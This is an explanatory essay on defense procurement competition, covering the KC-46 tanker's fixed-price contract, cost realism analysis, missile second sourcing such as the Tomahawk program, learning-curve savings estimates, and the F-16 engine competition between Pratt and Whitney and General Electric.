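The ceiling protected the Air Force's budget better than its schedule. Boeing was supposed to provide 18 combat-ready tankers by August 2017, but it didn't deliver the first tanker until January 2019. The cameras and screens that the crew use to guide the refueling boom worked so badly that Boeing had to design a new system, which is now due in 2028. GAO found that the Air Force also had to contribute more than $300 million to fixing deficiencies. Frank Kendall, Carter's deputy at the time of the award and later secretary of the Air Force, said that the service had not been skeptical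 enough of Boeing's optimistic account. He added that under a fixed price the buyer has to let the contractor do more or less what it wants, because the contractor carries the risk.

In November 2026 the Air Force ordered the last 15 aircraft under the original contract for $2.8 billion, up from about $2.47 billion for 15 a year earlier, according to Satam (2026), in *USAF Contracts Final KC-46 Lot of Original Production Deal*. It had planned a new competition for the next batch of tankers but now intends to buy 75 more KC-46s from Boeing without one. It says it will not sign until Boeing has fixed the vision system and other faults. Ortberg calls the new purchase an opportunity to "reprice" and wants a fair contract on which Boeing can make money.

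If Boeing charges what the new aircraft cost plus a normal profit, it recovers none of its old losses. If it charges more, the deal starts to look like the second half of a buy-in. To tell which is happening, the Air Force will need its own estimate of what a KC-46 costs to build, because no rival will bid this time.

### Do competed programs overrun more?

Boeing made several other fixed-price bids that went badly. In 2018 it beat Lockheed Martin to three major contracts, including those for the T-7 training jet and the MQ-25 tanker drone. Marillyn Hewson, then Lockheed's chief executive, told investors that her firm would have lost more than $5 billion if it had matched Boeing's prices. Boeing has since taken large losses on both aircraft. The buyer had Lockheed's higher bids before it chose, and they were apparently a good warning.

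These cases don't show that competition was the cause. Breaking Defense's *Boeing’s Air Force One replacement racks up $280M charge* (2026) puts Boeing's losses on the new presidential aircraft at more than $3 billion, but the pressure on the price came largely from President Trump's administration, which bargained hard for a fixed price. Costs also grew a great deal in the ten aircraft programs that Gansler and colleagues cited, which had no competition in production.

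A fair comparison is hard to make, partly because there are few competed contracts to study. Defense News reported in 2019 that GAO had looked at 183 major contracts and found competition in 31 percent, or about 57 of them.

Differences in the initial price also distort comparisons of cost growth. Suppose two identical jobs each end up costing the buyer $110 million. Competition drove the initial price of one down to $90 million, while a sole supplier negotiated $105 million for the other. Cost growth is 22 percent on the competed job and 5 percent on the other, although the buyer paid the same for both. Measuring only the initial price has the opposite effect, favoring competition by counting a bid that is too low as a saving. Wandland and Wickman (1993), in *Analysis of Cost and Schedule Growth*, noted that earlier studies had mostly estimated the savings from competition at the time of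 the award.

Fixed prices can also hide overruns, as they may have done in Fast's figures on prototyping. Trimble and Everstine report in *Red Ink Tops $16 Billion On Risky USAF Fixed-Price Defense Deals* that contractors have lost more than $16 billion on fixed-price Air Force contracts.

There is evidence that pressure to win makes people optimistic. The Department of Defense's *Performance of Defense Acquisition System 2015* (2015) found that unit costs grew by about 30 percent in programs that started when budgets were tight, against about 10 percent in other programs. The department said it did not yet understand the causes. One possible explanation is that when money is short, firms compete harder for fewer contracts and program offices compete harder for funds, so both have more reason to believe a low number. If this explanation is right, the optimism doesn't require anybody to lie,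 because firms whose managers insist on cautious estimates tend to lose to less cautious firms.

### Checking a price

The buyer can check a low bid by working out whether the firm could do the job for that price. This is called cost realism analysis. Long-standing federal rules require it for competitive cost-plus contracts, because the buyer will pay the actual cost whatever the firm proposed.

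Suppose Firm A bids $80 million to build a control system, made up of 400,000 hours of labor at $150 an hour and $20 million in materials. Firm B bids $95 million, with 500,000 hours at the same rate and the same materials. The buyer's engineers study A's plan and conclude that A has allowed too little time for testing the software and will need 520,000 hours in total. A's probable cost is then $98 million. If the engineers accept B's figures, B is the cheaper firm.

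The arithmetic is simple, but estimating the 520,000 hours requires someone who knows how long such software takes to test. That person also has to understand why A's plan differs from B's, since A may own tested software that it can reuse. A buyer without this knowledge might apply its own standard figure to every firm, and so erase the real advantages that the competition was supposed to find.

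B's bid makes the engineers' job easier because they can compare it with A's item by item and see that the firms disagree only about labor. They can then ask A to explain its labor figure. The totals alone, $80 million and $95 million, are not very informative.

Under a fixed-price contract, the buyer generally may not raise a firm's price in this way when it compares bids, but it can treat an unrealistic price as a sign that the firm has misunderstood the work or may struggle to finish it. A buyer that looks only at its own bill has little reason to check for this, as Carter's remark about the tanker suggests.

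An independent estimate starts from the buyer's own evidence instead of the firm's proposal. It matters that the estimators work outside the program office, because the staff there usually hope for a low number. The estimators may fit a formula to the costs of past programs, such as one relating an aircraft's cost to its weight. For this they need reliable records of what those programs finally cost, and they have to decide which programs resemble the new one. Or they may add up the labor and materials for each part, which takes engineers who understand the design.

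The hardest part of estimating the KC-46 tanker's cost was probably choosing which past programs to compare it with. Defense officials saw the tanker as a fairly low-risk job of fitting mature military equipment to an existing airliner. An estimator who agreed would have compared it with earlier conversions, while one who expected trouble with the software and the vision system would have used more difficult programs and estimated a higher cost.

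The government's estimate did show that the bid was low. According to GAO, the budget that defense leaders approved around the time of the award included about $5.3 billion for a development contract with a ceiling of $4.9 billion. The $5.3 billion was also somewhat higher than Boeing's own estimate. But the government's estimate did not indicate losses on the scale that followed, and the gap did not stop the Air Force from signing, because Boeing would pay for anything above the ceiling.

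## Second sources for missiles

A government buys missiles by the hundred every year, usually to a settled design, so it can pay a second firm, known as a second source, to make the same missile. It can seldom do this with a tanker or a fighter. According to *The Mechanisms and Value of Competition for Major Weapon Systems* (Dominy, Arnold and colleagues, 2011), the Pentagon bought several air-to-air missiles this way in the 1980s and 1990s, including the Sidewinder, the Sparrow and AMRAAM. The usual competitors were Raytheon, Hughes and General Dynamics.

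### How a rival learns to build the missile

In the leader-follower method, the firm that developed the missile (the leader) has to teach another firm (the follower) to build it. The government first gets the right to use the leader's technical data. The leader then hands over its drawings and manufacturing instructions and helps the follower use them.

For about two years, the government gives the follower small orders without competition so that it can learn the work, even though the leader could make the same missiles more cheaply. For example, when General Dynamics was learning to make the guidance set for the Tomahawk cruise missile, it received 10 kits in fiscal 1982 and 22 in 1983, then an order for 36 sets in 1984. The follower's product also has to pass qualification tests before the government will buy it in quantity.

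After that, the two firms bid against each other every year. Each may quote prices for several shares of the order, from 20 to 80 percent. The firm with the better offer gets the larger share, and the other gets enough work to keep its production line open. Near the end of the production run, the government may award the entire remaining order to one firm.

The leader has little reason to teach the second source well, since it is training a competitor. For example, when Pratt and Whitney was learning to build General Electric's engine for the F/A-18, General Electric had little incentive to give it detailed instructions. Competition did not begin until the tenth production lot, and it saved relatively little.

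The makers of the Tomahawk's parts were no keener on second sources. *Dual-Source Procurement in the Tomahawk Program*, a RAND study by Birkler and Large, describes how the program office dealt with two of them. Williams International, a small firm that made the engine, agreed to qualify a second source only after the government threatened to develop a different engine. It also got a 12 percent fee on every engine the other firm made. Litton, which made the inertial navigation unit, refused to license its gyroscope and accelerometer components to anyone except another of its own divisions, so its Canadian subsidiary became the second source. A parent company that owns both bidders has little reason to want them to expose each other's costs, although Litton pointed to earlier cases in which one of its divisions had underbid another.

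The follower also tests the drawings. Workers who have built a missile for years may know that a part needs an adjustment that nobody wrote down. A follower working from the drawings alone will discover the omission when the part does not fit. This helps the government, which otherwise can't easily tell whether its drawings are complete. But if the government supplied the drawings, the follower may be able to claim compensation for faults in them. Washington (1997), in *A Review of the Literature*, adds that some programs saved money by making fewer drawings or by not updating them when the design changed.

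### What the 1984 act allowed

In the early 1980s, newspapers ran many stories about $640 toilet covers and $436 hammers. Congress responded with the Competition in Contracting Act, part of *Public Law 98-369* (1984). The act required agencies to use "full and open competition" and to appoint officials to promote it, and strengthened losing bidders' rights to protest.

Second sourcing can conflict with full and open competition, because the government may have to exclude the best-placed firm from a contest so that another firm can learn the work. The act allowed this. Under *10 USC 2304*, which covered the Defense Department, the head of an agency could exclude a particular source to establish or maintain an alternative one. One permitted reason was that doing so would increase or maintain competition and probably reduce overall costs. Boger, Greer and Liao (1989), in *Competition in Defense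 Acquisition*, write that the act "stipulates" dual sourcing, but the text only permits it.

Congress went further a year later. Burnett and Kovacic report in *Reform of United States Weapons Acquisition Policy* that the defense authorization act for fiscal 1986 barred the Pentagon from starting full-scale development of a major system without a plan for competing sources through the end of production. The Pentagon could waive this requirement if competition would raise total costs without enough benefit. The Navy was the service most enthusiastic about competition. In November 1985 its secretary, John Lehman, made competition the preferred method for every program entering full-scale development.

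### The price of splitting an order

A factory usually makes its thousandth missile more cheaply than its tenth, because workers get faster and engineers find better methods. Cost analysts describe this with a learning curve:

cost at quantity n = cost of the first unit × n^b, where b = log₂(slope)

A slope of 90 percent means that cost falls by 10 percent each time the quantity doubles. The curve is flat at 100 percent, and a lower percentage means faster learning.

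Splitting an order equally means that each firm makes half as many missiles, so each stops one doubling short of where a single firm would have finished. If the average cost of the whole run follows a 90 percent curve, each firm's average is 1/0.9 times what a single firm's would have been, or about 11 percent higher. To get back to the original cost, competition must lower prices by 10 percent:

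| Slope of learning curve | Rise in average cost from an equal split | Price cut needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 5% |
| 90% | 11% | 10% |
| 85% | 18% | 15% |
| 80% | 25% | 20% |

An uneven split helps little. On a 90 percent learning curve, giving one firm 70 percent of the order and the other 30 percent still raises the average cost by about 10 percent.

The government also has to pay to set up the second factory. If a single firm would make 4,000 missiles for $4 billion and the second factory costs $80 million, the necessary price cut rises from 10 to about 12 percent. For 400 missiles at $400 million, the same factory raises it to 28 percent. Second sourcing therefore suits missiles that the government buys in large numbers and whose makers would learn little more from extra production.

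Gansler, Lucyshyn and Vorhis (2011), in *Impact of Continuous Competition on Operations and Support Costs*, object that this arithmetic assumes a single firm would move down the curve. They argue that firms learn because rivals force them to, and that a firm without a rival has little reason to. The record on missiles only partly supports this. Birkler and Large list six missiles that had one maker each, and most of their learning curves had slopes between 71 and 85 percent, which is faster learning than in the example above. The maker of the Harpoon missile learned more slowly, with a slope of 88.5 percent, but Birkler and Large regard that as an exception. Firms without a rival in production often cut their costs a great deal, so the buyer can't assume that a lone supplier won't do so.

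### The Tomahawk

The Tomahawk program is probably the best-documented success. General Dynamics made the airframe and assembled the missile, while McDonnell Douglas made the guidance system. The program office wanted one firm to guarantee that the whole missile would work, but General Dynamics would not guarantee another firm's guidance system. The office therefore proposed that each firm act as leader for its own half of the missile and teach the other firm, the follower, to make it, so that both could build complete missiles. The firms agreed after the office said it might give the work to a third company.

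Each firm was to get at least 30 percent of each year's order, and the bids would decide who got the remaining 40 percent. The Navy refused to pay for the second set of tools, so the firms bought their own and recovered the money gradually. They exchanged drawings directly rather than through the program office. This presumably spared the office many arguments about mistakes in the drawings, but it also gave the office less chance to learn of those mistakes.

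Competition began in fiscal 1985. The prices below are averages for both firms, in 1985 dollars:

| Fiscal year | General Dynamics | McDonnell Douglas | Average price per missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 180 missiles | 120 missiles | $1.04 million |
| 1986 | 206 | 139 | $0.96 million |
| 1987 | 160 | 240 | $0.70 million |
| 1988 | 332 | 143 | $0.59 million |
| 1989 | 99 | 231 | $0.56 million |

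The program office had two bidders from the start, but it did not find out how low they could bid until one of them had lost. For two years General Dynamics hardly lowered its price. Then McDonnell Douglas won the larger share with a bid about 15 percent lower, and General Dynamics cut its airframe price by 35 percent the following year. McDonnell Douglas raised its price in 1988 and lost. In 1989 it bid 37 percent below its 1987 price for the whole missile, which Birkler and Large could attribute only to a strong desire to stay competitive.

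The government learned from the second firm's prices almost immediately. In its first competitive bid, General Dynamics, which was new to guidance, apparently offered the expensive guidance set for the antiship version of the missile at a price that government analysts had not expected McDonnell Douglas to reach for another four years. This comparison rests on estimates because the new fixed-price contracts no longer required the firms to report guidance and airframe costs separately.

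A drawback of competition is that the government learns less about each firm's costs. Since 1962 a law had required firms without competitors to show the government their cost data before agreeing on a price. Boger and colleagues point out that the government gives up much of its authority to verify such data when it relies on competing bids. When Birkler and Large asked both firms for details of their 1989 costs, both refused.

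The program office also learned little from the rivalry about parts that both firms bought from the same supplier. Texas Instruments made the antiship missile's radar seeker for both of them, so the office could not tell from either firm's bid whether the seeker was overpriced.

Birkler and Large give four reasons for the Tomahawk's success. Setting up the second producer cost less than 2 percent of the expected production cost. General Dynamics had predicted that it would learn slowly on its own, with a slope of 91.6 percent, which was easy to beat. The yearly orders were large enough to support two factories. The program office also managed the competition well. Even so, the government needed to buy about 1,400 missiles to recover its extra costs, not the 500 to 600 it had forecast.

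The office wanted reliable missiles and a second factory in case of war more than it wanted to save money. Gansler and colleagues report that the missile's reliability rose from 80 to 97 percent.

General Dynamics argued that the Navy could have had low prices without a second producer. In 1985 it had offered to build all the missiles for several years, with prices fixed for the first three years, and it calculated that accepting the offer would have saved $189 million. The program office did not dispute this calculation but replied that General Dynamics had made the offer while facing a rival, and that nobody could count on further price cuts once the rival was gone. In 1988 General Dynamics bid well below the price it had projected for itself as sole producer. But the company's argument has some force, because a credible threat of competition can lower prices before the government has paid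 for much of the competition.

### When losing is profitable

A guaranteed share keeps the second factory open, but it also rewards high bids. If 400 missiles cost either firm $1 million each to make and the losing bidder is sure of 30 percent, the bids might work out like this:

| | Bid per missile | Missiles won | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | $1.05 million | 280 | $14 million |
| Firm B | $1.30 million | 120 | $36 million |

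Firm B loses but makes more money. Boger and colleagues call such a firm a "happy loser". The buyer learns almost nothing about the firm's costs from its bid.

In one contractor's real bids, published with the names and numbers disguised, the firm asked far more than seemed reasonable for the smallest share, where it had nothing to lose. Its price per missile also rose for the two largest shares, although a bigger order should have made each missile cheaper. Presumably it did not expect its rival to compete for orders of that size. The firm raised its prices in the second year, when experience should have lowered them.

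Maxwell (1988), in *The effects of competition on defense contractor pricing behavior*, found signs of such gaming in all five of the Sidewinder AIM-9M subsystems she studied, each of which had two makers. She also found that the firms were really competing, since the original maker cut its prices more once it had a rival and the newcomer matched those prices right away.

Dominy and colleagues recommend splitting orders more unevenly and credibly threatening to give a firm nothing that year if its bid is very high. The threat is awkward to carry out because a factory with no orders may close, leaving the government with one supplier again. The buyer also has to recognize an inflated bid. Boger and colleagues spotted the odd prices by comparing them with a curve of what the missiles ought to cost at each quantity. A program office that could not draw such a curve would have seen only which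 firm was cheaper.

### Where the 25 percent came from

Advocates of second sourcing have long said that it saves about 25 percent. Boger and colleagues trace the figure to 1965, when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a congressional committee that GAO had evidence of savings of about that size. He was referring to items that the government had once bought from a single supplier and later bought through competition.

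Others then repeated the number. Gansler and colleagues list Scherer in 1964, McNamara in 1965 and RAND in 1968 as reporting savings of 25 percent. These may not be three separate findings, because Boger and colleagues cite a 1968 RAND memorandum as their source for McNamara's remark.

Many of the early studies concerned small electronic parts, which are a poor guide to missiles. Washington describes a review of two of them in which 48 of the 55 items were not major systems. Most of the early studies also left out the cost of setting up the new supplier. He concludes that the true saving is probably far below 25 percent and that some competitions save nothing. For the missiles in his comparison, the studies disagree wildly about the same purchases:

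| Missile | Lowest estimate of savings | Highest estimate of savings |
|---|---|---|
| TOW | 9% | 48% |
| Bullpup | 14% | 46% |
| Shillelagh | −8% | 9% |
| Sidewinder 9B | −6% | 17% |
| Sparrow 7F | −25% | 14% |
| Sidewinder 9D/G | −71% | 1% |

The studies disagree because nobody ever sees the price that the government would have paid without a rival. Analysts usually estimate it by drawing a learning curve through the prices from before the competition and extending it. If the thousandth missile cost $1 million and the four-thousandth cost $700,000 under competition, the saving on that missile depends entirely on the curve:

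| Assumed slope without a rival | Predicted price of the 4,000th missile | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $810,000 | 14% |
| 85% | $722,500 | 3% |
| 80% | $640,000 | −9% |

The Tomahawk program office estimated the slope of the missile's learning curve at 87.1 percent from the first two production lots. It left out the next two lots because the firms already knew that competition was coming and might have lowered their prices. Including them would have changed the slope by only one point, to 86.1 percent, but reduced the estimated savings by about $500 million. Estimates of the total savings ranged from $433 million, by General Dynamics, to as much as $1.5 billion, by the program office.

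Inflation also complicates the savings estimates. Birkler and Large report a Navy estimate of $630 million in savings, unadjusted for inflation, which falls to $270 million in 1989 dollars after discounting later savings. Gansler and colleagues treat the same $630 million as 1982 dollars and convert it to $1.4 billion in 2010 dollars.

Studies of the Sparrow disagree even on whether competition saved money. Boger and colleagues put the loss on the AIM-7F version at 25 percent. Yet RAND's *Determining When Competition Is a Reasonable Strategy for the Production Phase* (2009) ranks the Sparrow among the two missile programs with the greatest savings, according to Dominy and colleagues. The leader had apparently kept its price artificially high until the follower put pressure on it. If so, a curve drawn through the leader's early prices would make competition look very effective, because part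 of the "saving" would be the removal of an overcharge.

When a firm cuts its price in response to a rival, the buyer still cannot tell how much the firm was overcharging. It may have been taking a large profit or wasting money. At a factory Birkler and Large visited in 1986, a program without competition employed 30 support engineers, while a comparable competitive program employed three. Such a firm could cut its price sharply even if its earlier profits had not been unusual.

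In a 1982 analysis of ways to buy AMRAAM, Kratz and Cox expected competition to produce an immediate price drop followed by faster learning. A later Navy study, described by Washington, found both effects in only one of six cases. In the other five, the price dropped at first and then fell more slowly than expected. This pattern seems more consistent with firms cutting padding in their prices than with firms discovering how to keep improving.

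The timing of a competition may also affect whether it saves money. Boger and colleagues examined seven weapons with two makers each. Competition saved money on three of them, when the aerospace industry was using between 64 and 76 percent of its capacity, and lost money on the other four, when it was using 82 percent or more. Firms with spare capacity bid on optimistic assumptions, while busy firms can ask for more. Seven cases are very few, and the savings themselves are disputed, but the idea is plausible. It also means that the buyer may learn more from a change in a bid about the firm's order book than about the cost of a missile.

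Falk (1990), in *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department*, found losses in all four missile programs he examined. He emphasized that each factory made fewer missiles per year. Also in 1990, Flynn and Herrin reported savings of about 14 percent on Navy weapons, though Washington says they did not count all the costs of competition. The evidence does not support a standard saving of any size. There is much stronger evidence that a leader's price often falls when a capable follower appears.

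### When one factory is not enough

By 2011 the Pentagon was buying smaller quantities, which made split orders harder to justify. The war in Ukraine later revived interest in second sources, mainly because the United States was struggling to replace the munitions it had given away. In 2023 it still depended on one company for the rocket motor of the Javelin antitank missile.

If the government wants more missiles than one factory can make, it will pay for extra capacity whether it hires one firm or two, so much of the expense of a second factory is not a cost of competition. But urgent orders fill both factories, and a firm that can sell everything it makes has little reason to reveal its lowest price.

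## The F-16 engine competition between Pratt and Whitney and General Electric

From 1984 the US Air Force split its orders for fighter engines between two firms. Unlike the rival missile makers, the firms built different designs. Pratt and Whitney sold an improved version of the F100, which already powered the F-15 and the F-16. General Electric sold the F110, which it had developed from a bomber engine. The Air Force could therefore compare two designs as well as two prices.

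Camm's study relies on Air Force contracts and interviews. *The Air Force and the Great Engine War* (Drewes, 1987) is an account by an Air Force colonel, who says in his preface that he wanted to tell a story in which the Air Force could take pride. Drewes is still fairly generous to Pratt, which he thinks built what the Air Force had asked for.

### Two faults and an argument about money

The F100's more alarming fault was stall-stagnation. If something disturbs the flow of air through a jet engine, the compressor blades can stall, much as a wing does, and the engine hesitates. Usually it recovers. In a stall-stagnation it doesn't, and fuel keeps burning without enough air to cool the engine, so the pilot has to shut it down and restart it in flight. F-15s had suffered 223 stall-stagnations by July 1977. An F-15 pilot had a second engine, but an F-16 has only one, so its pilot would have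 to restart it quickly, make an emergency landing or eject.

Mechanics adjusted the engines to produce less thrust, and the Air Force told pilots to be gentle with the throttle at high altitude and low speed. Pilots ended up watching their gauges when they should have been looking for the enemy. General Alton Slay, who ran the command that developed and bought the Air Force's weapons, had a stall-stagnation himself while taking off over Dallas, a few days before a congressional hearing on the engine.

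The other fault was a short life. Engine parts expand and contract each time a pilot pushes the throttle to full power and pulls it back, and they eventually crack. Drewes reproduces figures that the Senate received in November 1979:

| | Design requirement | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Operating time | 3,000 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Time at full power | 525 hours | 235 hours |
| Time at Mach 1.6 or above | 69 hours | 10 hours |
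| Full-throttle cycles | 1,765 | 10,360 (projected) |

Pilots were putting the engine through nearly nine times as many cycles per hour of operation as the designers had allowed for. Turbine blades broke, and the fragments could fly out through the side of the engine. The Air Force could find cracks in the engines without a rival contractor. In 1979 mechanics began looking inside the engines with a fiber-optic instrument that cost $23,000, and in one urgent check of 557 engines they rejected 23 percent.

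Some people in the Air Force already knew during the F100's development that cycles mattered, and the engine's buyers could have learned this from them. One engineer told Drewes that he had urged his superiors to make Pratt test the F100 against simulated missions, and that they had refused. In June 1970, four months after hiring Pratt, the same Air Force division hired General Electric to develop an engine for the B-1 bomber, and that contract did include a durability requirement. The division may have thought that a bomber could carry the extra weight better than a fighter could.

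Pratt still wanted full payment for changing a design that had met its specification. Air Force leaders complained that they had to deal with lawyers when they asked to discuss technical problems. Air Force staff once met some of Pratt's best engineers at an Atlanta airport hotel without telling Pratt's top managers. The managers had been holding back the engineers' good ideas for curing the stalls while arguing over terms.

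Some fixes were already working. One reduced the flow of fuel to the afterburner as soon as the engine began to stall. Between early 1976 and the end of 1977, the stall rate fell from 9 to 4.1 per 1,000 flying hours. The Air Force was paying for much of this work, and by the end of 1980 it had committed $419 million to a program to improve the F100.

So the Air Force had reason to think that Pratt could fix the engine, but it was much less sure what the repairs should cost. Its generals once believed they had agreed with Pratt to split the cost of a digital engine control, with the Air Force paying about $40 million. After they struggled to get the money from Congress, Pratt told them the project would really cost $100 million. They had no other supplier's figure to compare with Pratt's.

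### General Electric's demonstrator

General Electric had lost the contests to power the F-14, F-15 and F-16. In 1975 it used its own money to build a demonstrator, the F101X, from parts of its B-1 engine and a smaller fighter engine. Camm puts its investment at $20 million or more. President Carter canceled production of the B-1 in 1977, which left the firm with little military engine business and a strong reason to find another buyer.

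The demonstrator happened to address the Air Force's complaints about the F100. The B-1 was supposed to fly low, which requires a lot of throttle movement, so General Electric had worked hard to make the core of its engine last. The demonstrator also had a control system that continually adjusted itself as conditions in the engine changed, which effectively eliminated stall-stagnations.

General Electric made sure that influential people knew it was working on an alternative to the F100. In November 1977 Gerhard Neumann, who ran its engine business, visited General Dixon, the commander of the Air Force's fighter units, and mentioned the project. Shortly afterward, Dixon sent Slay a message complaining that all his fighting capability depended on one engine. Drewes suspects that General Electric may have influenced the message.

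The Air Force lacked the money to develop a second engine, but Congress had given the Navy $41 million for a new F-14 engine, and the Navy had not spent it. Air Force staff arranged to take control of $33 million of this money. In early 1979 the Air Force signed a 30-month, fixed-price contract with General Electric for $79.7 million. General Electric had to run its engine on the ground for at least 1,000 hours and deliver three engines for test flights. At the end of the contract, it had to tell the Air Force what engine life, reliability, upkeep and cost it would guarantee if full-scale development went ahead.

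The Air Force thus paid for evidence in the form of a working engine and a statement of how much its maker was willing to guarantee. The engine's flights in an F-16 went well, although a fuel tube cracked on the fifth and forced the pilot to make an emergency landing. According to Drewes, the results were so good that the program office considered making them secret to prevent a rush for the engine.

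The tests showed that a powerful fighter engine could avoid both of the F100's faults. Pratt's engineers might have said the same, but their managers would have charged for it. General Electric's engine gave the Air Force evidence that did not depend on Pratt's cooperation.

### Pratt's campaign in Congress

Pratt tried to stop the program by cutting off its funds. Senator Lowell Weicker of Connecticut, where Pratt had its headquarters, asked the Pentagon to suspend General Electric's contract. Other critics pointed out that General Electric was getting about 90 percent of the money in a supposedly competitive program. An Air Force general replied that Pratt had already received more than $2 billion to develop its fighter engines, compared with $700 million for General Electric's B-1 engine. Pratt's supporters on a House subcommittee moved $25 million from General Electric to Pratt, but the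 full committee moved it back.

Pratt's main argument against the new engine was that it was a successor to the F100, and Pratt wanted equal funds to develop a more powerful engine of its own. The argument was accurate, since the new engine produced about 28,000 pounds of thrust and the F100 about 24,000. The Air Force answered that it wanted reliability and cheaper upkeep, and that the extra thrust was incidental. Pratt had spent years building an engine for an Air Force that put thrust first, and it apparently did not believe that this priority had changed.

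General Electric lobbied too, and Congress apparently learned a good deal about the F100 as a result. People close to the events believed the company arranged a Senate hearing on the F100's problems in November 1979, when it was looking for more money for its own engine. Slay would have preferred to avoid the publicity, but he brought hundreds of charts and explained the faults in detail.

Camm concludes that Pratt's attempts to cut General Electric's funds, together with its unwillingness to fix the F100, united the Air Force behind General Electric. Strikes at two of Pratt's suppliers in 1979 also helped to build that support. At the worst point in 1980, the Air Force was 90 to 100 engines short, and two F-16s in a test program had to take turns using one engine. The strikes showed how vulnerable the Air Force was with only one supplier, though they gave it no evidence about either design.

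General Electric then had some luck. In 1981 President Reagan revived the B-1, and the Air Force decided to put a related General Electric engine in its tankers. Longer production runs for the shared parts helped cut the cost of producing the fighter engine by about 25 percent. That August the Air Force asked both firms, without commitment, what they might offer and at what price. The answers were so attractive that by the end of the year the Air Force had decided to hold a contest.

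Full-scale development began in the autumn of 1982, under fixed-price contracts of $65.4 million for Pratt and $109.3 million for General Electric. In December Pratt made an unsolicited offer to supply almost 2,300 engines with warranties at a fixed price, which it said would save about $3 billion. According to Drewes, Pratt was now offering what it had refused in 1977 and 1978, although some of the promises depended on the Air Force first paying to finish the improvements. The Air Force turned the offer down because it expected to get a better deal by holding the competition.

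### Warranties as forecasts

In May 1983 the Air Force asked for bids on about 2,000 engines. Each firm had to quote prices for a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the order, and to offer a warranty. Congress had required warranties for new fighter engines, but General Electric had planned from early on to use one to sell its engine, and had built a cost model to work out a reasonable price.

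The warranty had three main parts:

- For three years or 1,000 flight hours, the firm would repair defects or pay for the repairs.
- For eight years or 3,000 throttle cycles, it would cover the combustor and the high-pressure turbine. The engine also had to keep at least 98 percent of its thrust and use no more than 105 percent of the specified fuel.
- The firm had to name the rate at which mechanics would need to remove its engines from aircraft. It would owe the Air Force $25,000 for each removal above that rate, and the Air Force would owe it $25,000 for each removal below.

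These terms made it expensive for a firm to exaggerate its engine's durability. Suppose Firm A expects each engine to need two covered repairs at $50,000 each, and Firm B expects four. Firm A can sell its warranty for $100,000 per engine without losing money, while Firm B needs $200,000. If B claimed that its engine was as durable as A's and charged the same for its warranty, it would expect to lose $100,000 per engine. Similarly, a firm that expects 100 removals but promises 80 should expect to pay $500,000.

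A warranty price is useful because the buyer can't check a firm's forecast of durability until it owns the engines. With a warranty, the firm risks its own money on the forecast, so the buyer doesn't have to rely on the firm's word alone.

How much the buyer learns from warranty prices, however, depends on its ability to collect on the warranties. Drewes observes that airlines often had whole offices to enforce their warranties, while the Air Force had nothing comparable and its mechanics cared more about getting aircraft back into the air. If Firm B expects the Air Force to claim for only half of its four repairs, it can charge $100,000, the same as Firm A, and the Air Force can no longer see the difference between the engines in the prices.

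A firm may also have other motives for the price it sets. Pratt priced its warranty far lower if the Air Force bought every engine from Pratt than if it bought even one from General Electric. Air Force officials told Congress that the price would jump from about 9 percent of the support cost they expected to about 300 percent of it. The engines would presumably have worn out at the same rate either way. The Air Force could learn a lot from the two prices about how badly Pratt wanted the whole order, but neither looks like a straightforward forecast of repairs.

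General Electric's warranty became cheaper as its share of the order fell. Camm reports that Congress refused to pay Pratt's high price after the first round, and in later rounds Pratt's warranty cost about the same as General Electric's. Repeating the contest seems to have made the warranty prices more informative, though Pratt may have just been matching General Electric's price.

Camm doubted the participants' claim that the warranties had not changed the designs, because Pratt could expect to face a rival that sold its engine on durability. If he is right, the warranties also gave both firms a reason to build engines they could safely be candid about.

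### What the Air Force learned

On February 3, 1984, the Air Force ordered 120 engines from General Electric for F-16s and about 40 from Pratt for F-15s. The Air Force cited General Electric's lower support costs, strong warranty and plan for finding second sources for parts. Pratt nearly lost the entire order because of its all-or-nothing pricing. It still supplied more of that year's engines, because the Air Force had already ordered another 120 from it outside the contest.

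Both engines were much better than the F100 they replaced. Camm gives these figures from an Air Force briefing:

| | Earlier F100 | General Electric F110 | Improved F100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall-stagnations per 1,000 flight hours | 0.2–1 | 0 | 0–0.05 |
| Cost per flight hour | $585 | $215–315 | $285–345 |
| Maintenance hours per flight hour | 8.5 | 3.3–4.3 | 4.0–4.6 |
| Removals per 1,000 flight hours | 7.3 | 3.0–4.0 | 3.6–4.4 |
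| Life of hottest parts, in cycles | 1,800 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The briefing dates from August 1986, the month the first improved F100 reached an operational unit, so its figures for the new engines must come mostly from tests and estimates. They still suggest that both faults could be fixed, and in two quite different ways.

It is harder to say how much of this the Air Force learned from the rivalry, because much of the improvement in Pratt's engine came from a program the Air Force was already funding. As that program extended the core's life, the interval between major overhauls rose from 1,250 cycles in 1979 to 4,000 in the improved engine. Pratt had also begun working on stalls before General Electric had a contract.

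The yearly competitions cut prices only slightly. The bargaining power that Camm emphasizes helped more by making both firms more cooperative in the constant small negotiations over changes and improvements.

A buyer's bargaining power can also produce information. When Pratt refused to guarantee its engine in the late 1970s, the Air Force could not tell whether Pratt doubted the engine or was in a strong enough commercial position to refuse. Pratt's offer of guarantees in December 1982 suggested that commercial considerations had been important, although the engine had improved since then and some of the guarantees still depended on unfinished work. The Air Force got this evidence because Pratt was worried about losing business.

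As with the split orders for missiles, the Air Force's power was limited because it valued the competition too much to drop either firm completely. Both firms came to realize this, which gave them some room to take advantage.

General Electric also became less cooperative after it won. Drewes reports that by late 1984 some people who dealt with its factory thought it was controlling the flow of information much as Pratt had in the 1970s. He regards the tighter control as a normal result of rapid growth. An Air Force audit also found problems with General Electric's purchasing and quality control. In January 1985 the Air Force reduced the company's share of the next order from 75 to 54 percent, as a warning to both firms.

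### The office that understood engines

The Air Force could make good use of the competition partly because it had people who knew engines well. In 1977 it had gathered its engine programs into a single propulsion office. Most program offices close after buying one weapon, but this one continued as programs came and went. It had gone through four commanders by 1986, while many of its civilian managers remained. Its chief engineer for the F100 had worked on that engine from the beginning, and its manager for the General Electric engine had been chief engineer on the B-1 engine from which it was derived.

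The propulsion office had separate contracting sections for the two firms, so its staff learned how each one behaved over several programs. They could also compare one engine's problems with another's. In September 1980 a Navy F-18 crashed after a turbine disk broke in its General Electric engine. General Electric was using the same alloy in its new fighter engine. The office calculated how long the parts in its test engines would last and went ahead with the flights. When the Navy produced new data in May 1981, the office stopped flying, repeated the analysis and resumed four days later.

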